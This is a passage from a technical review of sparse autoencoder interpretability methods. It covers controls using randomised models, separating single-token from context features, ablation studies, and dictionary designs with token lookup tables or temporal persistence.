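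Sensitivity also falls as dictionaries grow. It averages between 0.92 and 0.94 in GemmaScope dictionaries with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in seven kinds of dictionary, including nested ones.

The true averages may be lower. The test covers only features that fire at least 15 times in two million tokens and still fire on at least 90% of their own excerpts when those excerpts are shortened. These conditions exclude 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries, and they favour features that need little context. A detector for one word easily meets the second condition and will also fire on nearly any new text that contains the word. Sensitivity is therefore a good test of whether a broad feature is reliable, but a single-token feature could pass it even in an untrained model.

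### Shuffling the weights of the one-layer model

To find out how much of their result came from the text alone, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model. This kept the values of the weights but removed the arrangement that training had produced. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's MLP activations.

The dictionary had many single-token features, including ones for "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. Other features fired on parts of recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX or code, but so arbitrarily that the researchers couldn't find a sensible interpretation.

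Single-token features probably survive because each token still has the same input vector every time it occurs, even though shuffling makes that vector meaningless. The random matrices that follow also transform it the same way each time, apart from what the attention block adds from earlier tokens. A common token therefore leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, which the dictionary can reconstruct with one feature. The tokens that attention mixes in might explain the patchy responses to LaTeX and code.

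In the simulation test, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the trained model's. The team classed a feature as single-token if the same token had the highest activation in all 20 examples from its top interval. The shuffled model had more of these features, and they were purer, with many firing on the same token even at their weakest. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as neurons. The median doesn't show this difference because it will be high if more than half of a dictionary's features are easy to label, however poor the rest are.

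Features from the trained model got higher hand ratings, partly because three of the 14 points depend on the next tokens a feature makes more likely, which are arbitrary in a shuffled model. A perfect single-token feature in a shuffled model could still score 11, above the mark of 8 for "quite interpretable", so a feature could rate well by hand even if it exists without any training.

### Random transformers with up to 6.9 billion parameters

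Heap and colleagues ran a broader version of this control on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights in the layers | Input vectors for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights | Trained |
| Randomised, including embeddings | Random, as above | Random, but fixed for each token |
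| Step 0 | The model's own starting weights | The model's own starting vectors |
| Control | Trained | New random noise at every occurrence |

The TopK dictionaries were trained on the residual stream and had 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions, with 32 active per token. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then labelled and tested 100 features from each dictionary.

For Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained model and all three random models overlap, while the control is close to chance. The control's failure shows that the test doesn't pass everything. Unlike the control, the random models have a consistent vector for each token.

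Heap and colleagues report that random versions of small models such as Pythia-70M scored relatively low, and that the gap between random and trained models narrowed at larger sizes. They compare this with Bricken's one-layer study, which they say shows that automated scores distinguish random from trained models well. But in that study, the shuffled model had a higher median score than the trained one, so automated scores can fail in very small models too.

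Someone who reads only the automatic labels can easily mistake single-token features for abstract ones. In layer 20 of a fully randomised Pythia-6.9B, one feature fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label describes nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. Another feature from a randomised model fires on "tasks", and its label refers to responsibilities and jobs in professional settings.

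Label scores can also fail to reveal a bad dictionary. Heap and colleagues trained a deliberately restricted dictionary for Pythia-1B, with only twice as many features as dimensions and four active features per token. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the usual dictionaries, but its label scores were similar.

A short piece of algebra helps explain how a random network can yield tidy features. Suppose that each input is a sparse combination of directions plus a little noise, $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

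$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}+W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are active, so a dictionary may still recover them. A random network may also add sparse structure of its own. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a random two-layer network, the outputs for sparse inputs were only slightly easier to describe sparsely than those for noise, although the inputs had differed greatly. Some regularities in a dictionary could therefore come from the network's architecture, before any training. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserved or added sparsity matters more in transformers.

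### Random directions in the dictionary itself

Korznikov and colleagues keep the language model trained and randomize part of the dictionary instead. Their main tests use dictionaries of 73,728 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In the table, the explained variance is for JumpReLU dictionaries with about 160 active features per token. The editing scores are for BatchTopK dictionaries and measure how well changing the features alters one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

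| Dictionary | What stays random | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Decoder directions, which can move only to a cosine of 0.8 with their start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | Decoder directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder vectors | 0.60 | 0.63 |

In detection scoring, the BatchTopK dictionary with a soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88, and the fully trained one averaged 0.90. The gap is also small when a single feature is used to identify a concept such as sentiment or a programming language. At 225 active features per token, the trained and frozen-decoder dictionaries both reach an accuracy of 0.70, and the frozen-encoder dictionary reaches 0.65. This test uses the best of tens of thousands of features for each concept, and some features are bound to match by chance.

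The soft-frozen result is only limited evidence against detection scoring, because both the decoder and the encoder can still learn. A cosine of 0.8 lets each decoder direction turn up to 37 degrees, so it can be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times any perpendicular unit direction. The encoder is free to learn, and it determines when a feature fires, which is all that detection scoring measures. Freezing the encoder is a better test of whether random firing patterns look meaningful, and in that case only about 30% of features score above 0.7. Detection scores can therefore be used to distinguish learned firing patterns from random ones, but not to determine whether the decoder directions are fully learned.

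Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen design because they had noticed decoder directions staying near their starting points in ordinary training. That can't be true of every dictionary. About half the features in Gerasimov's GPT-2 dictionaries reappear from almost every random start, so their directions must come mainly from the activations. Comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds should also show whether they were soft-frozen. Suppose two features start perpendicular to each other and to a third direction, and both turn as far as they can towards that direction. Their cosine similarity is then only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the 0.7 needed for a match.

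The same study gives a separate reason to distrust explained variance. The researchers made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and all equally common. A BatchTopK dictionary of the right size and sparsity explained about 67% of the variance but recovered three of the directions, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. When some directions were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three methods recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Real activations have correlations that this data lacks, so the percentages may not apply to them, but the preference for common patterns matches what Dooms and Wilhelm found for tokens in GPT-2.

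Some of these tests come from SAEBench, a standard collection of measures for dictionaries. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies SAEBench to snapshots taken throughout training and finds that scores on some measures get worse as a dictionary trains.

### Measures that separate trained from untrained models

A high score is evidence that a model learned a feature only if learned features get high scores more often than features that would exist without training. Suppose that 60% of the features from a trained model score above 0.9, and 55% of the features from a randomly initialized version of the same model do. A score above 0.9 then multiplies the odds that a feature came from the trained model by 60/55, or about 1.09, which is very weak evidence. For single-token features, the ratio may even be below one.

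Those features aren't necessarily errors. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still carries information about its input forward, so a dictionary that detects information about a token may be describing the activations correctly. They claim only that average label scores fail to show what training adds, not that dictionaries miss it. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

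Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference between trained and random models in token entropy, which they weight by activation strength and measure on a feature's strongest examples. Entropy rises with depth in trained models, but in random models it tends to be lower and doesn't rise in the same way. High entropy alone doesn't distinguish a trained model, because the noise control also has high entropy in every layer. But in Pythia-6.9B, only the trained model has features that combine high entropy with a high label score, meaning that they respond to many different tokens for a reason the label captures.

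Entropy doesn't separate learned single-token features from unlearned ones, since both score low, so their effects on the output are more useful. A feature for " P" can fire on the same tokens in a trained and a shuffled model, but only the trained model has learned which word endings tend to follow. In Bricken's next-token test, the median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained model's features, 0.53 for its neurons and 0.50 for the shuffled model's features. The shuffled model was bound to fail because its output weights are random, but a trained model's features can fail too, so the test is informative about each feature.

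Reappearance across seeds also differs between trained and untrained models. Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable features in a randomly initialised GPT-2. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares trained and random models without a dictionary, by searching the raw dimensions of three larger models for features. Its average scores are between 0.76 and 0.84 for the trained models and between 0.60 and 0.68 for random versions, where 0.5 is chance. An unsupervised search of the random models found one candidate feature in 600 attempts, and its tokens, which included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo", had nothing obvious in common.

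None of these measures is specific to a feature type. Single-token features don't need a trained model, while Bricken's team found no readable context features in the model with shuffled weights. It is less clear whether token-in-context features need training, because random attention could mix enough surrounding text into a token's activation to produce some of them. Counting each type in trained and random versions of the same model, with hard negatives to tell the types apart, would show how many features of each type depend on training.

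## Interventions on the text and on the features

Researchers edit a text to find which part of it makes a feature fire, and change the feature's activation to see whether the model depends on the feature and how it affects the rest of the model. Ratings and comparisons across seeds don't show these things.

### Separating a token from its context

The simplest edit keeps a token and removes the text around it. Two related edits move the token into unrelated text, or put a different token in its place. An ideal feature of each type would respond as follows:

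| Feature | Token alone | Token in unrelated text | Different token in the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token: "the" | Fires | Fires | Doesn't fire |
| Bigram: "York" after "New" | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |
| Context: mathematics | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Fires |
| Token-in-context: "the" in mathematics | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |

The bigram and token-in-context features give the same results, but restoring the earlier tokens one at a time, as Dooms and Wilhelm did, should tell them apart. The bigram feature needs only one earlier token, while the mathematical feature needs enough of them to reveal the subject. Inserting a token into the middle of other text, instead of giving it to the model alone, also avoids putting it in an unusual position.

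### Inserting a feature's top tokens

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses this kind of insertion on features that seem to detect reasoning. The researchers collected 1,000 excerpts of worked reasoning, such as step-by-step solutions to math problems, and 1,000 excerpts of ordinary text, each at most 64 tokens long. They kept the 100 features (out of 16,384 in most cases) whose highest activations best separated the two groups.

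They had a mathematical reason to suspect that these features detect words. Suppose reasoning text adds to the activation a fixed cue of length 1, such as a direction for "wait", and a varying part of about the same length, spread evenly over 400 other perpendicular directions. An L1 penalty of weight λ shrinks each component by λ/2, as before, and drops any component smaller than that. If λ is 0.2, the cue keeps 90% of its length. A typical component of the varying part is only 0.05, below the cut-off of 0.1, so the code loses about 99% of that part's squared length. A real dictionary can learn directions that suit common combinations, so this calculation is a reason to test for word detectors, not evidence of them.

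The study's concentration score is the share of a feature's activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. Because of the preselection, the earlier figure of 30% to 78% of features scoring above 0.5 also describes only the 100 features chosen in each setting, not the whole dictionary. The figure varies with the text, from 30% to 52% for mathematics problems and from 63% to 78% for general questions, partly because the preselected features largely differ between the two datasets. A high score doesn't rule out a role for context, since a feature that activates only on "the" in mathematical text would score 1.

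Token injection directly tests whether a feature's top tokens drive it. For each feature, the researchers inserted usually three of its top tokens into 500 excerpts of ordinary text. They tried eight methods, including placing the tokens at the start, scattering them and inserting common bigrams, and kept the method with the largest effect. They measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. They counted a feature as at least weakly token-driven if *d* was 0.2 or more and the difference was statistically significant.

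In the 14 main settings, between 45% and 90% of the features passed. In two further settings, both with Gemma 2 models, 43% passed. Trying eight methods probably didn't produce many false positives, because with 500 texts in each group a *d* of 0.2 is about three standard errors, but a *d* of 0.2 is still a small shift. At the stricter threshold of 0.8, 23% to 66% of the features passed in the main settings and only 1% to 8% in the Gemma 2 models.

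A large *d* also doesn't mean that the tokens reproduce a feature's response to reasoning. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, injecting the tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text, which the paper describes as parity. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text, so a few very active features probably dominate the average. Placing the tokens at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of the features in this setting, and the comparison was with unaltered text, so some of the effect could come from the tokens' position or from disrupting the text. Inserting random tokens in the same places would measure how much.

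### Features that need more than a few tokens

Gemini 3 Pro tested 248 of the remaining features from the main settings by looking for counterexamples. In up to ten rounds, it wrote ordinary text meant to activate each feature and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to activate it. It classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature.

One feature in Gemma 3 4B responded to sentences with a pattern like "To do this, I first need to... Then...". It fired on directions to a ruined temple, but not on a paraphrase of its own examples that avoided the pattern. The feature isn't tied to one token or subject, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the usual types.

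A feature that usually tracks reasoning could still fail this test if Gemini found a few exceptions. Some paraphrases also turn first-person planning into a short summary, so it's debatable whether they preserve the reasoning. The results are good evidence that these features depend on wording. They don't show how the model uses the features, and a detector for "wait" could still affect what a model writes next.

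### Ablation and pinning

In the one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues, the effects of ablation and of pinning (holding a feature at a high value while the model generates text) agreed with the features' logit weights. For ablation, this is largely arithmetic, because with no later layers, removing a feature with activation $f$ lowers a token's logit by about $f$ times the feature's logit weight for that token. Ablation mainly adds information about the size of the effect. If the activation is 2 and the weight is 0.5, the logit falls by 1, which divides the token's odds by about 2.7. This would lower a probability of 20% to about 8%, but the same fall in the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million would hardly change the output.

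Pinning shows what a feature can do in text where it would normally be inactive. If a pinned feature makes the model write a certain kind of text, the feature is sufficient to produce that text, but it may not be necessary when the model writes such text normally. Ablation on real text is better evidence of whether the model ordinarily uses the feature, although it can miss a feature if other features have the same effect.

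Very strong activations can also disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with a feature's meaning. In the reasoning study, the researchers separately added three features to Gemma 3 12B's activations at twice their highest observed strength. Accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so two of the features probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all.

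### Deleting single-token features

Cho and colleagues ran many more ablations in deeper models. Their decoder-based detector selected features that point towards one token's input vector. They ablated each selected feature wherever it was active in 4,096 web excerpts and measured the change in its token's logit.

In 178 of 208 layers, deleting single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than deleting other features from the same dictionary with similar average strength when active. Significance was corrected for the number of tests. Most of the exceptions were in Gemma 3 1B.

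| Model and dictionaries | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in logit | Layers whose deletions disrupt a later layer | Features whose token stays within twice its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 25 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 25 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 41 of 42 | 62.1% |
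| Gemma 3 1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 24 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 24 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 10 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 11 of 32 | 95.5% |

Cho and colleagues describe the features as causally necessary, but most of the effects are tiny. A change of −0.0024 lowers a token's odds by about 0.2%. The median effect is large only in Llama 3.1 8B, where the odds fall by about 31%.

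The comparison features may also have made the test too easy. The researchers measured them at the positions where the single-token features were active, but don't mention requiring the comparison features to be active there too. If they were often inactive, that would explain why their median effects are so close to zero (between 0 and −0.0012), since deleting an inactive feature changes nothing.

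The average change by token type was −0.522 for digits, −0.220 for function words, −0.070 for proper nouns and −0.063 for other nouns. Deletion moved the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of digit features, 38% of function-word features and 13% of features in each noun group. These averages combine six models and many layers, so part of the difference could come from layer depth if digit features are more common in the layers with the largest effects.

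### Detecting a token and predicting it

A model's logits at any position score the *next* token. If a feature fires on "Manhattan", the test measures how much the deletion changes the score of a second "Manhattan" immediately after the first. But a feature that detects "Manhattan" is probably more useful for predicting other words that tend to follow that word, and the test doesn't measure the effect on those predictions. The model's overall next-token loss, which Gerasimov and colleagues used when they removed stable and unstable features, would include that effect.

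The test makes more sense for a feature that predicts its token. One feature that Cho and colleagues list for "al", in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, seems to be an example. Neuronpedia explains it as "the word et", so it apparently fires on "et" and predicts the "al" in "et al." It is a single-token feature for "et" by the usual definition. The detector uses only decoder directions, so it can't distinguish a feature that detects a token from one that predicts it.

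### Early and late layers

In Gemma 2 2B, the token's logit drops more in later layers. With GemmaScope, the average change is −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. With BatchTopK, it is −0.006 and −0.182. This pattern would be expected if early features more often detect their token and late features more often predict it.

Deletions in early layers disrupt the layers after them more than deletions in late layers do. The researchers measured this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the activations at each later layer, and checked whether the reading for the token had changed. In the Gemma models, deletions in the first quarter of the layers caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption as those in the last quarter.

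However, early layers have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 later layers on average, while one in the last quarter has two or three. If the total is a sum over later layers, this difference alone would produce a ratio of about nine. Only one of the four ratios is higher, at 16 for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B. There is fairly good evidence that early deletions affect later layers, but only weak evidence that they affect each later layer more strongly than late deletions do.

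### How much follows from the selection

The way the detector chooses features may guarantee part of the late-layer effect. At the end of the model, subtracting a feature with activation $f$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ changes the logit of token $t$ by about

$$\Delta z_t \approx -\frac{f\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{u}_t)}{s},$$

where $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the token's column in the final matrix and $s$ is the scale factor from the last normalisation step. Some models use the same vector for a token's input and output. Gemma 2 does this and Llama 3.1 8B doesn't, according to Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. In Gemma 2, a feature that points towards a token's input vector must therefore also point towards its output vector. The detector requires a cosine similarity above 0.2, so $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{u}_t$ is positive and the logit must fall, apart from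 small changes in the normalisation. In earlier layers, the rest of the model can strengthen or cancel this direct effect.

Cho and colleagues tested a version of this objection. In five layers of Gemma 2 2B, they found 315 other features whose similarity to the token's input vector was within 0.02 of a single-token feature's. These had a median effect of almost exactly zero, compared with −0.0032 for the single-token features. But few close matches exist, and the formula depends on a feature's activation as well as its direction. If the matched features were mostly inactive at the positions tested, their near-zero effect doesn't rule out the objection.

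Llama 3.1 8B is better evidence that the effect isn't just a result of selection, because its input and output vectors are separate. Its logits still fall significantly in 31 of 32 layers. Unlike in Gemma 2, the drop doesn't grow with depth. The average change is −1.83 in layer 1, between about −0.3 and −1.0 in most later layers, and −0.11 in layer 30.

Even in Llama, direction accounts for part of the result. In layer 1, the other features that were most closely aligned had an average effect of −1.32, compared with −1.91 for the single-token features. Deleting almost anything that points towards a token's input vector may leave later layers with less information about which token is there. This effect would be real, but it wouldn't require a dedicated feature for the token.

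### Why LlamaScope features look redundant

Cho and colleagues also read the token's rank with the logit lens at the layer of the deletion. They count a token as recovered if its average rank stays within twice its earlier value. The token recovers for 96% to 98% of LlamaScope's single-token features, compared with 62% to 71% in most of the Gemma dictionaries. They interpret high recovery as redundancy, meaning that other features in the same layer also represent the token.

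"Recovery" is a misleading name, because the rank is measured before any later layer could restore it. The measure shows only that the rank didn't change much. This criterion is also easier to meet for a token that already ranks low. A fall from 20th to 45th counts as a failure, but a fall from 40,000th to 70,000th counts as recovery. Since Llama's input and output vectors differ, a direction that identifies the current token may have little effect on its rank under the logit lens, especially in early layers. This property of Llama, rather than redundancy among its single-token features, could therefore explain the high recovery rate. The large drop in Llama 3.1 8B's final logits is also hard to reconcile with redundancy.

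The study's summary presents the contrast with GemmaScope and BatchTopK as a comparison on the same language model, but its LlamaScope results come only from Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model derived from Llama. The comparisons within one model are all between other dictionaries:

- Among 627 pairs of GemmaScope and BatchTopK features for the same token, deleting the BatchTopK feature disrupted later layers more, with an average score of 15,537 compared with 8,554. Recovery was nearly the same, at 67.5% and 65.6%.
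- Among 142 pairs of community-trained TopK and JumpReLU features of the same dictionary size, in layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, deleting the JumpReLU feature changed the token's rank more, by 311 places on average compared with 200.

GemmaScope uses JumpReLU, so the comparisons give opposite results. Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation function alone can't explain the differences. They suggest that the rest of the training recipe could, including the data, the length of the decoder vectors and any later conversion. To support this, they compare two JumpReLU dictionaries for the same layer. Deletion typically made the token's rank about 4.2 times worse in the community dictionary and 1.4 times worse in GemmaScope, which fixes the length of its decoder vectors.

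The opposite directions are weaker evidence than they seem, because they depend on the measure. In the same community dictionaries, when about 25 features are active per token, TopK features have a larger effect on logits than JumpReLU features (−0.152 compared with about −0.04). TopK's effect shrinks to −0.036 when 100 features are active, probably because each feature then carries less of the information. These results show that a feature's effect depends on how its dictionary was trained, but not that training explains LlamaScope's high recovery rate, because the study didn't compare dictionaries trained with the LlamaScope and GemmaScope recipes on the same model.

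### Describing features from their weights

A deletion test needs a prediction about which outputs should change. Liu and Deng get theirs from the weights, without running the model on any text. They compare each feature's encoder vector with the input vectors of all tokens to find the tokens the feature fires on, and they calculate its logit weights to find the tokens it predicts. These tokens can differ. For example, the feature that fires on "et" predicts "al".

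They classify a feature as semantic if its scores concentrate on a coherent group of tokens, using three measures:

- the ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings;
- the model's vectors for those tokens are similar;
- a few tokens have much higher scores than the rest of the top 100.

In Gemma 2, the predicted tokens meet all three conditions for 24% of features in the 2B model and 26% in the 9B model. The share is highest in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted tokens meet the conditions for almost no features in the early layers but for over half in the last layer. For recognised tokens, the share is very high in the first layers and almost zero after the first third of the model. These results support the distinction between detecting and predicting tokens.

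The method can therefore describe a large minority of features, but the exact share depends partly on the definition used. Liu and Deng set each threshold for predicted tokens at the median of one layer, two-thirds of the way through the model. Half the features in that layer therefore pass each condition by construction, so at most half can pass all three, and only about 12.5% would if the conditions were independent. The pattern across layers changes little with other thresholds, but the overall share has not been shown to be as stable. The spelling condition could also exclude useful features, such as one that predicts a range of mathematical nouns.

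To check the predictions, they deleted 100 semantic features per tested layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each one with a non-semantic feature of similar decoder length that fired at the same position, because deleting an inactive feature has no effect. The semantic feature had the larger effect on its top token in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median absolute change in the logit was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

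These effects are much larger than most that Cho and colleagues report, probably because Liu and Deng tested each feature on the text that activates it most. Some effect is again to be expected, since they chose the token that the feature's direction promotes most. The test still shows that later layers don't cancel the direct effect, and that it can be large when the feature is very active.

Attention can use features without a clear group of tokens to move information between positions. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier ones. Liu and Deng used the next layer's weights to find features that focus a query on a few other features, or that attract attention from several queries. Deleting these features on the texts that activate them most typically changed attention at least 43 times as much as deleting matched features for queries, and at least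 9 times as much for keys.

In Gemma 2, features with a coherent group of tokens tend to have weaker attention scores than other features, but in the early layers of Llama, features that recognise input tokens can have stronger scores. Some single-token features may therefore help later positions find a particular word, an effect that would be largely undetected if we measured only the token's own logit. So far, this comparison uses only weights. Deleting Llama's early single-token features and measuring attention in ordinary text would test whether they have this role.

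## Dictionaries trained to separate tokens from context

Deleting a single-token feature shows how the model behaves without it, but leaves the dictionary's other features unchanged. Researchers can instead train a new dictionary that has another way to represent the current token, and examine the features it learns. Dooms and Wilhelm did this by giving every token its own vector. Three later designs rely on a text's topic usually lasting for many tokens, while the token itself changes at every step.

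### A separate vector for every token

The tokenized autoencoder of Dooms and Wilhelm adds a lookup table with one learned vector for each item in the vocabulary. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ at a position where the current token is $t$, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{b}_d+W_{\text{lookup}}(t).$$

Each table vector starts as half the model's activation for that token when only the beginning-of-sequence marker precedes it. The encoder starts as half the transpose of the decoder. Without the halving, each part would roughly reproduce the activation on its own, so their sum would overshoot. The table also needs a learning rate up to 100 times higher than the rest of the network, because training updates a token's vector only when that token occurs.

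The encoder has the same form as in an ordinary dictionary and still receives the whole activation, including the part that identifies the token. Researchers can therefore compute feature activations without knowing the token, which they need only for the reconstruction. In the comments on the online account, a reader proposed also subtracting the table vector from the encoder's input. Dooms and Wilhelm replied that they had earlier removed the token directions from the encoder, and that this made features harder to interpret. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should fire on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" in the right context, but such features tended not to when the token directions were removed.

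In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the tokenized dictionaries reconstructed activations as well as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. That count excludes the table vector, which would add only about 3% at 30 active features. Across layers 5 to 11, the tokenized dictionaries reached the final scores of ordinary TopK dictionaries 6 to 10 times faster.

The method also helped in Pythia-1.4B. The added cross-entropy loss, as a fraction of the model's own loss, fell from 0.076 to 0.045 in layer 12, from 0.081 to 0.055 in layer 16, and from 0.155 to 0.121 in layer 20. These are reductions of 41%, 32% and 22%, so the benefit may shrink with depth. The dictionaries were trained on only 70 million tokens, so the trend could change with more training.

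A table for GPT-2 adds about 50,000 vectors to a dictionary of 12,288 features, so some of the improvement could come from size alone. Dooms and Wilhelm report that a tokenized dictionary with 6,144 features beat an ordinary one with 49,152, and the two have a similar number of vectors when the table is counted. This is fairly good evidence against size as the explanation, but the ordinary dictionary was still improving slightly faster when training stopped.

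### What the remaining features respond to

Fewer than 5% of the features in the tokenized dictionaries fired on any single unigram. Part of this drop follows from the design, because each token's table vector starts from that token in isolation, which leaves the features little to reconstruct. Dead features may also lower the percentage. In layers 5 to 10, between 10% and 50% of the tokenized features were dead, in some cases twice the share of dead features in the ordinary TopK dictionary.

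A feature that ignores isolated tokens can still depend on a short phrase. Dooms and Wilhelm categorised 26 features from the start of one tokenized dictionary. Only one responds to an overall theme, film plots. Seventeen respond to parts of words, short phrases or phrases with a gap, such as "to" followed by any token and then "and". Two depend on repetition or a sequence of similar items, four activate too weakly to judge, and two remain unexplained. The token lookup table seems to have replaced single-token features mostly with n-gram features.

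In a blind comparison, the authors rated 20 features from each of five layer-8 dictionaries for complexity and consistency. The complexity scale runs from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning), and the consistency scale runs from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (no exceptions).

| Dictionary | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| res-jb | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| L1 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| L1 with table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| TopK | 3.4 | 1.7 |
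| TopK with table | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The L1 comparison may not show the effect of learned token vectors. In the paper's reconstruction tests, a mistake kept the L1 variant's table from training. The rated dictionary may well be the one used in those tests, since both are from the same layer, but this isn't stated in the paper. If it is the same one, its table still supplied a fixed vector for every token, and the rise from 1.1 to 2.9 is evidence about fixed rather than learned vectors. The TopK comparison is less likely to have this problem, though in online comments the authors mention several released sets of dictionaries with fixed tables.

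The scores for res-jb are a further reason for caution. Res-jb is also an ordinary L1 dictionary, yet its features scored 1.4 points higher for complexity than those of the paper's own L1 dictionary. Both tokenized dictionaries scored only 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than res-jb. If individual ratings vary by about one point, the difference between two averages of 20 ratings each has a standard error of about 0.3, so this gap could easily be due to chance.

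### Rewarding features that last

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) use the order of the tokens instead of their identity. They reserve the first 20% of the dictionary for high-level features and the rest for low-level ones. As in a nested dictionary, the high-level features have to reconstruct the activation alone, and then the whole dictionary reconstructs it.

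An extra term in the loss makes the high-level features similar on neighbouring tokens. If $\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}$ is the list of high-level activations at position $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the term for one text in a batch of $N$ is

$$-\log\frac{\exp s\big(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)},\mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)},\mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)} .$$

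The loss also includes the same comparison in the other direction. The numerator rewards similarity to the previous token of the same text, and the denominator penalises similarity to tokens from other texts. Without that penalty, high-level features that never change could satisfy the loss.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the result by training classifiers on feature activations from multiple-choice exam questions. The tasks were to identify the subject of the question, the particular question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. For Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the temporal design did much better than ordinary and nested dictionaries on the first two tasks, with little or no loss on the third. Its explained variance was at most 0.01 lower.

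The loss trains the high-level features to match a token to its own text among many others, which is close to identifying the question. The subject result is more informative because the training had no subject labels, but a subject also stays the same throughout a question. These tests show that the high-level features carry information that persists across a text, but are weaker evidence that the features capture meaning in any richer sense.

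Settings that improve accuracy on one kind of information can reduce it on another. Giving half the dictionary to high-level features in Pythia-160M raised accuracy by 9 points for the question and 2 for its subject, but lowered it by 8 for part of speech. Comparing each token with a random earlier one, instead of its neighbour, raised the question score by 11 points and lowered the part-of-speech score by 10. A researcher using the method must therefore decide in advance how much of the dictionary should describe lasting information, and over what distance.

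The division into two groups may also be fragile. Bhalla and colleagues measured how sharply features change between neighbouring tokens, with lower scores for smoother features. In Pythia-160M, high-level features scored 0.09 and low-level ones 0.17. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained their own version and found the reverse, with 0.18 for high-level features and 0.11 for low-level ones. The two studies agree on Gemma 2 2B.

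### A learned timescale for each feature

Luo and colleagues' own design, from July 2026, has no fixed groups. Each feature has a state $h_j$, which combines its previous state with its new activation $a_j$:

$$h_j^{(t)}=\lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)} .$$

The decoder reconstructs the activation from these states. Training also fits each feature's persistence $\lambda_j$. Suppose a feature fires once with activation 10. With $\lambda_j = 0.1$, its state is 9 on that token, 0.9 on the next and 0.09 on the one after. With $\lambda_j = 0.9$, its state starts at 1 and fades slowly, to 0.9 and then 0.81. A feature with high persistence therefore has to fire repeatedly to reach a high state.

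Most features became fast. Training started every $\lambda_j$ at about 0.62, and one of the features that the researchers place in the slowest 1% for Pythia-160M has a value of only 0.369. So at least 99% of that dictionary's features keep no more than 37% of their state from one token to the next, or 14% after two. The published examples show what the two ends of the scale contain:

| Model | Group | Persistence | Typical text |
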